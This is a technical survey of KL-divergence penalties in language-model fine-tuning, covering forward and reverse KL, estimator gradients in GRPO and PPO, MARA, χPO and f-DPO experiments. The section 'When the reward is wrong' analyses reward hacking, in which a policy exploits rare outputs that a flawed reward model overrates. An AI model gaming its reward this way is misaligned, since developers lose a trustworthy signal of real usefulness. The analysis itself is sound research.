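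*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues for forward KL on the grounds that reverse KL confines the policy to answers the base model can already give. The reverse KL optimum multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(r/β), so a probability of zero stays zero. The paper's objective combines a forward KL penalty with an entropy bonus. Its optimum gives some probability to answers the base model cannot give, with more going to those with higher rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues show that without the entropy bonus, forward KL gives such answers probability only if at least one of them earns a higher reward than every answer the base model can give.

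A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so the trap only limits how much an answer's probability can grow, and that limit is loose when the penalty is weak. At β = 0.01 the limit is a factor of exp(100), and the one-in-a-million answer would take almost all of the probability under reverse KL too. In practice, such an answer more likely stays rare because the policy never produces it during training, so its reward is never observed, and changing the penalty does not fix that.

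### Fine-tuning as a Bayesian update

Reverse KL has a property that the other penalties lack. Writing the reward as β log exp(r/β) and collecting the logarithms turns the objective into

expected reward − β · KL(policy‖base) = β log Z − β · KL(policy‖target)

where target(y) = base(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z, and Z is the sum that makes the target's probabilities add up to 100%. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof in full. Z doesn't depend on the policy, so maximizing the left side means minimizing the reverse KL from the policy to the target. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that the gradients also agree, up to the factor β, at every step of training and not only at the end. Everything the previous section said about how reverse KL fits behave, including the weak pull on answers that have nearly vanished, therefore applies to the fit between policy and target.

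Korbak and colleagues read the formula for the target as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior over texts before any feedback, the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the target is the posterior. Two answers with equal rewards keep their proportions because both are multiplied by the same factor. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight, and halving β has the same effect as observing the same evidence twice. A small β can therefore produce an overconfident model from ordinary evidence, which matters especially when the reward model was trained on ratings from people who disagree.

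Rewards also accumulate over successive rounds of training. If a developer trains on one reward, then uses the result as the base model for training on a second reward with the same β, the final target is the same as if they had trained once on the sum of the two rewards. Ten rounds on the same reward at β = 0.1 have the same target as one round at β = 0.01. A penalty that seems strict in each round may therefore allow a lot of total drift.

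In the Bayesian reading, Korbak and colleagues separate choosing the target ("modelling") from getting the policy to match it ("inference"), two steps that reinforcement learning tends to blur. Either can fail without the other. Suppose a developer wants a model that never curses but otherwise behaves normally. The natural target is the base model with all cursing texts removed and every other text's probability scaled up by the same factor. That target preserves everything except cursing, so if the trained model also becomes repetitive, the failure is in inference. Korbak and colleagues also argue that RLHF succeeds because of the penalty, since reward maximization without a divergence leads to degenerate text, while methods that minimize a divergence without reinforcement learning, such as one that minimizes the forward KL from a target, work about as well as RLHF.

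Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, as Bai and colleagues had found, and that it offers little help with choosing β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises a more practical difficulty, which is that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training when the policy reaches a certain KL distance. At the same distance, the penalties yield more reward from the reward model but no more of what people want. Stopping early can also distort the proportions of equally rewarded answers, as in the earlier three-answer example.

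No similar identity exists for a forward KL penalty. Up to a constant, raising the probability of an answer y changes the penalized objective at the rate r(y) + β · base(y)/policy(y). If training were minimizing the forward KL from some target h, the rate would be h(y)/policy(y). Setting the two equal gives

h(y) = β · base(y) + (r(y) − c) · policy(y)

with c a constant. This "target" changes whenever the policy changes. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that no fixed distribution can play the role of h unless the reward is trivial, and that intuitions about forward KL fits don't automatically carry over to forward KL penalties. To minimize the forward KL from the reverse KL target, a developer would have to train the policy to imitate samples from that target. Methods that generate many answers, keep those with high rewards and imitate them are an approximation to this.

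The result is narrower than the phrase "may not be mass covering" on the paper's project page might suggest. The forward KL target still guarantees each answer a much larger minimum share of its original probability than the reverse KL target does. At β = 0.1 and with rewards between 0 and 1, that minimum is one eleventh under forward KL and about one part in 22,000 under reverse KL. However, the forward KL penalty does not tend to balance the high-reward answers against each other.

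### Changing the reward instead of the penalty

If the target is the problem, a developer can choose a different one. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which does this by adjusting the reward. In each batch of sampled answers, the method finds those whose reward reaches a threshold, and picks as an anchor z the one with the highest probability under the base model. Every answer y that reaches the threshold then receives the reward

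r(z) + β · (log base(z) − log base(y))

while the rewards of all other answers stay the same. Under reverse KL, the added term exactly cancels the base model's preference, so all good answers become equally likely in the target. For the two solution methods with base probabilities of 19% and 1%, treating each as a single text, the bonus for the rarer one is 0.29 at β = 0.1 and only 0.003 at β = 0.001.

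The cancellation is exact only for reverse KL. Under forward KL with β = 0.1, the same bonus would give the rare method 87% and the common one 6% at the optimum. But GX-Chen and colleagues report more balanced answers with both penalties, so their forward KL runs may have stopped well short of the optimum.

In many MARA runs on the "1 or 2" task, the model learned to give the two numbers almost equally often while still using the correct format. Across checkpoints, MARA matched ordinary training on correctness and produced more diverse answers with either KL penalty.

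In a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, another small model, on English chat prompts, using a reward model to score its answers. They then tested it on prompts designed to invite varied answers. They drew ten answers to each test prompt, estimated how many were meaningfully distinct, and scored the answers with a reward model not used in training. GRPO and RLOO are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

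| Model | Training reward | Reward from the second model | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors in the last column are about 0.25, so ordinary training caused no clear loss of distinct answers here. Only the forward KL version of MARA stands out. All four trained models scored below the base model on the average difference in meaning between answers (0.19 against 0.22), and MARA did no better than the others.

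The third experiment used a language model that writes chemical formulas and rewarded molecules that should bind to a target protein and be possible to synthesize. At the easier of two reward thresholds, MARA found 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules within 10,000 evaluations, compared with 6,569 for the established REINVENT algorithm. However, MARA's molecules covered a narrower range of chemical structures, scoring 59 on a measure of spread compared with 67 for REINVENT.

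This limitation is foreseeable in a method that equalizes the probabilities of individual texts. An answer with many accepted phrasings gets a larger total share than one with few, and a strange text that passes the threshold gets as much probability as a sensible one. MARA also doesn't strictly preserve the base model. If a view with a 5% share and a view with a 95% share both score well, MARA gives them equal shares. That may be good for brainstorming, but it is wrong for a model whose spread of answers should reflect its confidence or the distribution of opinion in a population.

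### When the reward is wrong

So far the reward has been an accurate measure of what the developer wants. Usually it isn't, and much of the reason for having a penalty is that keeping the policy close to the base model should keep it in the region where the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a small reverse KL doesn't guarantee this. The paper treats the measured reward as true usefulness plus an error, and considers the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

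Suppose the chance that a base-model answer gets a reward above t is 1/t³. Rewards above 10,000 then occur once in 10¹² answers. A policy that produces them once in a thousand answers, and otherwise behaves exactly like the base model, gains at least 10 in average reward at a reverse KL of only 0.02 nats. Raising the cut-off to one million and lowering the frequency to one in 100,000 gives the same gain at a reverse KL of 0.0003 nats. If the extreme rewards are all errors, true usefulness has not improved. With an exponential tail, where the chance of a reward above t is exp(−t), the first policy would have a reverse KL of about 10 nats.

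By ordinary measures, such a policy preserves the base model almost perfectly, since 99.9% of its answers still come from the base distribution. Forward KL is even less sensitive to the change, at 0.001 nats, but chi-squared is about one million. The gain in average reward can't exceed the square root of the product of chi-squared and the reward's variance under the base model. If that variance is finite, a small enough chi-squared therefore rules out a large gain.

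Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing a KL penalty makes true usefulness grow without bound if usefulness has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of true usefulness. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 sequences from a chat model with one of them. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs that one of the reward models overrated. If 1% of answers had used the best input they found, KL divergence would have risen by 13 nats and reward by roughly 0.02.

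The threat is therefore mostly hypothetical for reward models like these, and it disappears when rewards are bounded, as in training with verifiable rewards. But errors in real reward models are probably not independent of usefulness, and the search covered a tiny part of all possible texts. Kwa and colleagues infer that the KL penalty cannot fully explain RLHF's success.

Even bounded rewards can mislead when a policy relies on answers that the reward model has hardly seen. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for reward models trained on comparisons between the base model's own answers. Such a reward model is accurate for common answers but may be badly wrong for rare ones, and reverse KL lets the policy raise a rare answer's probability by an exponential factor. Huang and colleagues therefore add a chi-squared penalty, which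 limits the factor to roughly 1 + R/β, where R is the range of the reward. They keep the KL term because chi-squared alone can cut an answer's probability to exactly zero, which breaks the formula they need for training.

In one of their examples, the base model gives a safe answer 50% of the time, two rare answers 5% each and a bad answer 40%. The safe answer has a reward of 0.5, the bad one 0, one rare answer 1 and the other 0. In a dataset of ten comparisons, there is a 12% chance that neither rare answer appears, which leaves the reward model with no data to tell them apart. If it swaps their rewards, the reverse KL target at β = 0.1 puts 94% on the worthless rare answer, and its average true reward is 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the base model. Adding the chi-squared term at the same β gives a target with 26% on the worthless rare answer and 72% on the safe one, and an average of 0.36.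 With the same swapped rewards, reverse KL alone reaches at most 0.34 at any β.

The advantage is protection against errors in the reward model. If the reward model is equally likely to be right or wrong, both targets earn about 0.5 on average, because reverse KL gains as much when the model is right as it loses when the model is wrong. Huang and colleagues also show that adding a term for imitating the base model's answers, which amounts to a forward KL penalty, doesn't solve the problem. Such a term keeps the answers that lose probability from falling as far, but it doesn't cap the probability of the answer that gains.

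Unlike a floor, a ceiling protects the base model's behaviour indirectly, by limiting how much probability any one answer can gain. If a high-reward answer starts at 5% and can grow only about fivefold, most of the probability must stay on other answers. This preserves the safe answer in the example, even though the combined penalty's floor is still roughly exp(−R/β), no better than reverse KL's. The same ceiling would also limit the growth of a rare answer that is correct.

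Huang and colleagues train with the combined penalty by modifying direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the formula for the reverse KL target to learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, χPO, replaces DPO's log u with u + log u. They tested both methods on summarization with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. At β = 0.05, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8% after one pass through the data. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. At β = 0.005 and four passes, χPO won 51.6% and DPO won 0.5%.

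Some of this robustness comes from a stronger total penalty, since χPO adds a second penalty at the same β. At their best settings, the two methods are statistically indistinguishable. χPO's clearest benefit is that a badly chosen β or too much training does far less damage.

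## Analysis of training code: which divergence is actually penalized

Training code can't calculate the divergence exactly, because that would require summing over every possible text. Instead, it samples a few answers, usually from the policy, and estimates the divergence from their probabilities under the two models. The choice of estimator and where the code applies it can change which divergence training reduces. For example, the widely used algorithm GRPO is intended to penalize reverse KL, but its standard code follows the gradient of forward KL.

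### Three estimators

The usual estimators go back to a blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*. For an answer y sampled from the policy, let w = base(y)/policy(y). Then

k1 = −log w

k2 = ½ (log w)²

k3 = w − 1 − log w

The average of k1 over the policy's answers is the reverse KL by definition. But individual values vary a lot, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that an estimate from a small sample can be negative, which a KL divergence never is. k2 is never negative, but its average is close to the KL only when the two models are similar. k3 adds w − 1 to k1. Since w averages 1 over the policy's answers, this leaves the average unchanged, and it makes every value zero or more.

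The table applies all three to the earlier example in which fine-tuning cuts answer C a hundredfold.

| Answer | Base | Policy | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 73.6% | 0.051 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| B | 25% | 26.3% | 0.051 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| C | 5% | 0.05% | −4.6 | 10.6 | 94.4 |
| Average over the policy | | | 0.048 | 0.0066 | 0.048 |

k1 and k3 have the same average, but 97% of k3's average comes from C, which appears once in 2,000 samples. In a batch without C, k3 gives 0.0013, which is far too low, while k1 gives 0.051, which is about right. k3's reputation for low variance therefore holds only while the policy stays close to the base model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, demonstrated the problem with a narrow Gaussian and a reference five times as wide. The true reverse KL was 1.13. In four runs of 10,000 samples each,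 k1 came within 0.01 of that value every time, and k3 gave between 0.66 and 0.98.

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

Training needs the gradient of the penalty, meaning how the penalty changes as the model's weights change. For any estimator K, the average penalty is Σ policy(y) · K(y), and the weights affect both factors. By the product rule, the gradient is

Σ K(y) · ∇policy(y) + Σ policy(y) · ∇K(y)

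Training code usually computes only one of these two terms. PPO, the algorithm used in early RLHF, treats the estimate as a fixed number and subtracts it from each answer's reward, which gives the first term. GRPO adds the estimate to the loss, which the software differentiates and minimizes. The software can't differentiate through the sampling of answers, so GRPO's method gives only the second term.

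For k3, the second term works out as follows:

Σ policy · ∇(base/policy − 1 + log policy − log base)

= −Σ (base/policy) · ∇policy + Σ ∇policy

= −Σ base · ∇log policy

= ∇KL(base‖policy)

The sum Σ ∇policy is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, which leaves the gradient of forward KL. Tang and Munos (2025) published this derivation in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, though they call forward KL the "reverse" direction because it reverses the one developers intended. They describe the effect as incidental. A developer could multiply the added w − 1 by any constant and still have an unbiased estimate of reverse KL, but the penalty in the loss would be that constant times the forward KL. If the constant is zero, k3 becomes k1 and the penalty disappears.

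The same calculation for the other combinations gives the expected gradients in this table.

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | reverse KL | none |
| k2 | not a divergence | reverse KL |
| k3 | reverse KL minus forward KL | forward KL |

k3 in the reward is harmful to rare behaviour. When the policy does give the neglected answer C, this code subtracts 94β from its reward. At β = 0.05 that is 4.7, whereas a correct answer typically earns 1, so the policy learns to avoid C even more. k2 in the reward has the same fault in a milder form.

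Liu and colleagues compare the penalties by the coefficient on each sampled answer's gradient, which is −log w for reverse KL and 1 − w for k3 in the loss. For C these are −4.6 and −99, so k3 pushes a neglected answer's probability back up much more strongly. For an answer that has risen from 0.1% to 50%, they are 6.2 and 0.998, so at the same β, GRPO's k3 penalty is only about a sixth as strong against a rare answer becoming this common.

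In practice the samples are often slightly out of date, because the code updates the policy several times on one batch or generates answers on separate machines. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which weights each version of KL needs in this case. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the company that introduced GRPO, describes one such correction, which multiplies k3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the older policy that produced the sample. Differentiating this ratio also supplies the missing first term, so the multiplier for each token becomes −log w, as in reverse KL.

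DeepSeek made the change for stability, and reports that the old version caused the most trouble with tokens whose probability had fallen far below the reference model's. Forward KL pushes the probabilities of these tokens back up most strongly. The correction gives developers the penalty they intended, but also removes the accidental protection for these tokens.

### Experiments with the estimators

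Tang and Munos checked the derivation in a simulation with 100 possible answers. With k3 in the loss, training converged to the forward KL target rather than the reverse KL one. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on mathematics problems at β = 0.001. k3 in the loss and the correct reverse KL gradient produced nearly the same reward at each distance from the base model. Tang and Munos suggest the policy stayed so close to the base model that the two KLs were almost equal. However, they measured distance by reverse KL, which barely changes when a rare answer disappears, so the experiment can't rule out a difference for rare behaviour.

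In a second experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model learned to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model and started much further from its target. The correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while using k3 in the loss reduced it only a little. This comparison also measured only reverse KL, so it doesn't show which version covered more of the larger model's answers.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) measured coverage more directly in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, trying k1 and k3 each in the reward and in the loss. k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β from 0.05 to 1, and k1 in the loss made several runs unstable. Training was stable with k1 in the reward (reverse KL) and with k3 in the loss (forward KL per token). Of these two, k3 in the loss kept the forward KL from the base model lower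 and the entropy higher in the Qwen runs, on both mathematics and biology questions.

This matches the derivation's prediction, but it came with lower accuracy. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss, by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and by 16% and 4% for Llama. Higher values of β also lowered accuracy, so k3 in the loss may just have been the stronger penalty in these runs. Comparing the two at equal reward would separate the effect of the penalty's strength from the effect of the divergence's direction.

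Liu and colleagues instead compared k2 and k3 in the loss, with a much higher β of 0.5. The table shows average benchmark scores for their larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 |
| k1 in the loss (no expected effect) | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| k2 in the loss (reverse KL) | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| k3 in the loss (forward KL) | 31.4 | 25.5 |

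At this strength, whether the penalty worked mattered far more than its direction. The k1 row also shows that a published training recipe can list a β of 0.5 and still have no effective penalty. In the experiment with a smaller model, k2 kept slightly more entropy than k3, the opposite of what Shah and colleagues found for reverse and forward KL. The two groups used different values of β and different placements, and neither result settles which direction keeps more variety.

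Moving the penalty into the reward doesn't always work either. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried it with GRPO on three Qwen3 models, and all three runs collapsed. Shah and colleagues had used RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only by the penalty, so the division cancels β and a penalty meant to be tiny has as much influence as the reward normally would. Yao and colleagues avoid this by adding the KL term after the division.

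### Answers the policy no longer gives

The policy's own samples rarely include C, but when they do, the correction is large. Many training programs cap the size of each update, which would remove most of that correction. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the multiplier equals a chi-squared divergence, with the base model and the policy in the opposite order from the chi-squared penalty discussed earlier. The variance is 4.9 in this example, and about 500 if C's probability has fallen ten-thousandfold.

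Liu and colleagues describe the variance as infinite when the policy can't produce an answer at all. With a finite number of samples, the failure is harder to see. If C never appears, w is 0.95 for every sampled answer, so the estimate doesn't vary and contains no information about which answer is missing.

Real training runs give such answers few chances to appear. Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt, which gives a 0.4% chance that at least one is C. Their runs of about 200 steps used 32 prompts per step from a set of 7,300, so each prompt was used less than once on average. If the model lost an answer to a particular prompt, training on that prompt would almost certainly not correct the loss. Any protection would have to come from corrections on similar prompts, which change the same weights.

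Reverse KL has the same problem, since it is estimated from the same samples. k1 does reflect the loss of C indirectly, because A and B have become more likely, but making them less likely doesn't favour C over any other answer the policy might give.

Samples from the base model avoid this problem, but generating them takes extra computation. Most training code already loads the base model to score the policy's answers, but writing an answer token by token takes much longer than scoring a finished one. Since the base model never changes, a developer can generate its answers once and store them. The forward KL gradient, −Σ base · ∇log policy, doesn't require the base model's probabilities once the samples exist, so training on stored answers is ordinary imitation and doesn't require keeping the base model in memory. Liu and colleagues say RLHF rarely uses forward KL because it is difficult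 to estimate from the policy's own samples.

### Tokens and whole answers

Most code computes the penalty one token at a time. For reverse KL, this doesn't change the value, because the divergence between whole answers equals the sum of the per-token divergences, averaged over texts sampled from the policy. It does change the gradient, because an early token affects which tokens follow and therefore the later penalties. Yao and colleagues show that the correct multiplier for a token includes the log-ratios of all later tokens, while a per-token loss includes only its own. If an ordinary first word leads to text that the base model would almost never generate, the per-token loss doesn't discourage that word. In the imitation experiment by Tang and Munos, gradients for whole answers reduced the divergence faster than per-token ones.

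With k3 in the loss, the per-token penalty follows the gradient of forward KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, but the positions come from the policy's own texts. Tang and Munos point out that this isn't the gradient of any divergence between whole answers. Suppose the base model answers "New York" or "Los Angeles" and the policy has almost stopped saying "Los". The penalty pushes the probability of "Los" back up, but it applies to the word after "Los" only in the few samples that begin that way. A rare solution to a math problem may need hundreds of tokens after it departs from the common one, and the penalty rarely applies to them.

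Applying k3 to whole answers would be worse, because the ratio w for an answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. If an answer's log-probability has fallen by 20 nats, w is about 485 million. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses k2 for this reason when training models that don't write strictly from left to right.

A more promising option is to calculate each next-token divergence exactly, over the full vocabulary. An exact forward KL would pull "Los" back on every sample, including those that begin with "New", although it still wouldn't cover what comes after "Los". The obstacle is memory, according to *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023). The paper also describes a shortcut in AlpacaFarm, an early RLHF codebase, which replaces negative values of k1 with zero. k1 is negative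 for tokens that have become less likely, and in the reward these negative values act as a bonus for using those tokens again. If C were a single token, the shortcut would make the expected pull on it about ninety times weaker.

### The reference model and the choice of no penalty

A KL penalty protects the base model's behaviour only if the base model is the reference. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the GRPO baseline penalizes distance from the policy that generated the current batch. Without that penalty, GRPO collapsed when rewards were sparse, so the penalty helps stability. But it limits only how far the policy moves in each round of training, and many small steps can still take the policy far from where it started.

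Other recipes periodically replace the reference with the current policy. As with the repeated training rounds discussed earlier, k rounds then have the same target as one round at β/k. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports experiments in which resets produced much higher true reward than lowering β, which the shared target can't explain. A published β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reference model and the number of resets.

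Some developers use no KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that in domains such as mathematics, a weak penalty or none can improve performance. Shah and colleagues cite DAPO, a 2025 training recipe for reasoning, as an argument against any KL penalty, on the grounds that removing it allows more exploration and saves memory. They also note that Prime-RL, an open training library, seems to have dropped its KL loss. In RLHF, by contrast, Lambert still describes a KL penalty as the norm in 2026. Omitting the penalty is thus an established choice for training with verifiable rewards, but these examples are too few to show how common this is, and only DeepSeek's comes from a model developer's own report.

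The earlier result that equally rewarded answers keep their proportions at the optimum requires a penalty. Without one, a policy that always repeats a single correct solution does as well as a policy that keeps them all.

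## Experiments with preference data: swapping the divergence

The advice to choose forward KL for variety comes largely from experiments with preference data, which records people's comparisons of pairs of answers. The experiments date mostly from 2023 and 2024, and most used models with fewer than three billion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, still gives this advice, recommending starting with reverse KL and trying forward KL "if diversity is critical".

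Preference data suit this comparison because the loss can include the formula for the divergence directly. The developer doesn't have to estimate a penalty from the policy's own samples, which avoids the estimator problems of reinforcement learning.

### A loss for each divergence

The Bradley-Terry model is the usual way to turn comparisons into rewards. It assumes that people prefer answer w to answer l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If w's reward is 1 higher than l's, this probability is 73%.

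By the earlier formula for the optimum, each answer's reward is r(y) = βf′(u(y)) + λ, where u = policy(y)/base(y). The constant λ is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Wang and colleagues therefore train the policy directly on the pairs by minimizing

−log σ(β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l))

where u_w and u_l are the ratios for the preferred and the rejected answer. They call the method f-DPO. Under reverse KL, the expression inside σ is β(log u_w − log u_l), which is ordinary DPO. Under forward KL it is β(1/u_l − 1/u_w).

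The derivation works only if the optimum gives every answer nonzero probability. If an answer has zero probability, the constraint that probabilities can't be negative adds an unknown term to its reward. This term differs between answers, so it doesn't cancel. Forward and reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon and the α-divergences between the two KLs avoid this problem because f′ falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero, so the optimum never gives an answer zero probability. The method excludes chi-squared, whose optimum can give answers zero probability, and total variation, whose f′ has no inverse.

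### Accuracy and variety on Pythia 2.8B

The main experiment used Pythia 2.8B, an open model, and Anthropic's HH dataset, which contains conversations with a preferred and a rejected reply. The base model was Pythia after supervised fine-tuning on HH. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 replies to each test prompt and measured their variety in several ways. Self-BLEU measures how much the replies' phrasing overlaps, so a lower score means more variety. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

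In the DPO code that the experiments built on, accuracy is the share of pairs in which training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's. Guessing would score 50%. The last column of the table uses the loss formula at β = 0.1 to show how many times less likely the rejected answer must become for the formula to give the observed preference a 95% probability, if the preferred answer's probability stays the same.

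| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 | 6 × 10¹² |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 | 10¹³ |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 | 2,000 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 | 250 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 | 81 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 | 30 |

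In a smaller experiment that trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, entropy followed the same order, from lowest under reverse KL to highest under forward KL. Wang and colleagues conclude that a developer can trade accuracy against variety by choosing the divergence.

However, these measures are weak evidence of what the models preserved. The table has no row for the base model, so it doesn't show how much of the original variety any of the six models kept. Self-BLEU and distinct-2 also measure only variety of wording. A model scores well on both if it gives the same advice in 25 different wordings, and badly if it names 25 different people in otherwise identical sentences. The experiment also doesn't test whether rare facts or unpopular opinions survived.

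Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the models' answers to open-ended questions. GPT-4 preferred the Jensen-Shannon model to the reverse KL model, although the Jensen-Shannon model was slightly less accurate. The α-divergence models also lost to Jensen-Shannon, and forward KL did slightly worse than the α-divergence models. The models were weak by current standards. In one comparison, the Jensen-Shannon model won with an explanation of molecular biology that kept repeating a sentence about ribosomes.

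### Did forward KL simply learn less?

The forward KL model had more variety than the reverse KL model, but its accuracy was 13 points lower. The reverse KL model learned about four times as much about people's preferences, measured by how far each model's accuracy exceeded the 50% expected from guessing. A model that has learned little stays close to its base model and keeps that model's variety, whichever direction of KL is used as the penalty.

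The last column of the table supports this explanation. Under forward KL, the loss nearly stops lowering the rejected answer's probability once that answer is 30 times less likely. For an answer of 100 tokens, that is a cut of about 3% per token. Under reverse KL, the loss keeps lowering the probability until the cut is about 25% per token. Raising the preferred answer's probability hardly helps under forward KL, because it can add at most β to the expression inside σ, which at β = 0.1 takes the model's confidence from 50% to 52.5%. The column also explains why Jensen-Shannon, often described as a compromise between the two KLs, behaves almost exactly like reverse KL here, since its loss requires a similarly large cut.

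Accuracy depends only on which answer gained more, so a loss that stops early doesn't by itself explain low accuracy. Uneven gradients may partly explain it. The gradient on an answer's log-probability has a factor of 1/u under forward KL, which is absent under reverse KL. If a preferred answer becomes 100 times less likely during training, its gradient gets 100 times the weight under forward KL, and a few such answers can dominate a batch.

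Using the same β for every divergence therefore doesn't make the comparison fair. By the same calculation, reverse KL at β = 0.86 would also require only a 30-fold cut. Wang and colleagues trained reverse KL models at β = 0.9 for a separate experiment, but they report only the calibration of those models. The models' accuracy and variety would have been a much better comparison for forward KL at β = 0.1.

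Some evidence suggests that a larger β has the same effect as swapping the divergence. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write formal mathematical proofs. Reinforcement learning with a strong reverse KL penalty made just three test problems unsolvable within the sampling budget, as did training with a divergence closer to forward KL. The experiment used a proof checker rather than human preferences, so it supports the objection only by analogy.

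The two directions may well still differ after matching. In the earlier three-answer example, forward KL left the worst answer with nearly four times as much probability as reverse KL did at the same average reward. But that answer had less than 1% of the probability under either penalty, so the difference would barely affect a count of word pairs.

### A higher sampling temperature

Developers can also add variety after training by raising the temperature, a constant that divides the score of every possible next token before the softmax. Temperatures above 1 make unlikely tokens more likely. Wang and colleagues sampled the same models at three temperatures.

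| Model and measure | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, distinct-2 | 0.062 | 0.151 | 0.657 |
| Forward KL, distinct-2 | 0.093 | 0.210 | 0.708 |
| Reverse KL, self-BLEU | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.798 |
| Forward KL, self-BLEU | 0.852 | 0.834 | 0.757 |

Forward KL produces more varied text at every temperature, which Wang and colleagues take as confirmation of the pattern. But temperature affects variety more than the choice of divergence does. Raising the reverse KL model's temperature from 1.0 to 1.4 more than quadruples its distinct-2 score, while switching to forward KL raises it by 39%. Interpolating between the columns suggests that reverse KL would match forward KL's variety at a temperature of roughly 1.1 by distinct-2, or 1.2 by self-BLEU. Its accuracy on pairs would still be 67.2%, because accuracy is calculated from the model's probabilities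 and doesn't depend on the sampling temperature.

This comparison has two weaknesses. Accuracy on pairs doesn't measure the quality of the sampled text, which a higher temperature can damage. Self-BLEU is also an unreliable measure of diversity. By this measure, the reverse KL model's replies were slightly more varied at temperature 0.6 than at 1.0, although distinct-2 was less than half as high at 0.6.

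Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that raising the temperature can make text incoherent. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on the HH data with DPO and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. At the normal temperature, the model often named the doctor Amelia. At 1.4, the names and relationships varied more, but one story degenerated into stray words and fragments of code.

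Their own method, Soft Preference Learning, changes the temperature of whole answers instead. It gives separate weights to the two parts of the reverse KL penalty, the entropy term and the base-model term. If the entropy weight is T times the other, the optimal policy is

policy(y) ∝ DPO policy(y)^(1/T)

where T acts as a temperature on complete answers. This keeps the answers in the same order of probability, which raising the temperature token by token doesn't guarantee. At T = 2, the stories varied about as much as those from DPO at 1.4, with far less damage to the text. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety, but their remedy keeps both parts of reverse KL and only reweights them. Mass-covering is evidently not the only way to get variety back.

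However, neither kind of temperature preserves the base model's proportions. Suppose two answers with equal rewards have probabilities of 19% and 1% under the base model. Doubling the temperature of whole answers changes their ratio from 19 to 1 to about 4.4 to 1. Raising β leaves it at 19 to 1, because β doesn't affect the ratio between answers with equal rewards. Raising the temperature may be preferable for varied stories, but raising β is preferable for opinions or confidence levels that should keep their original shares.

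### Calibration and distance from the base model

Wang and colleagues also prove a link between divergence and calibration. If two models have a KL divergence of D on a prompt, their expected calibration errors differ by at most

2√(2D)

averaged over prompts. A policy that stays close enough to a well-calibrated base model must therefore be well calibrated too.

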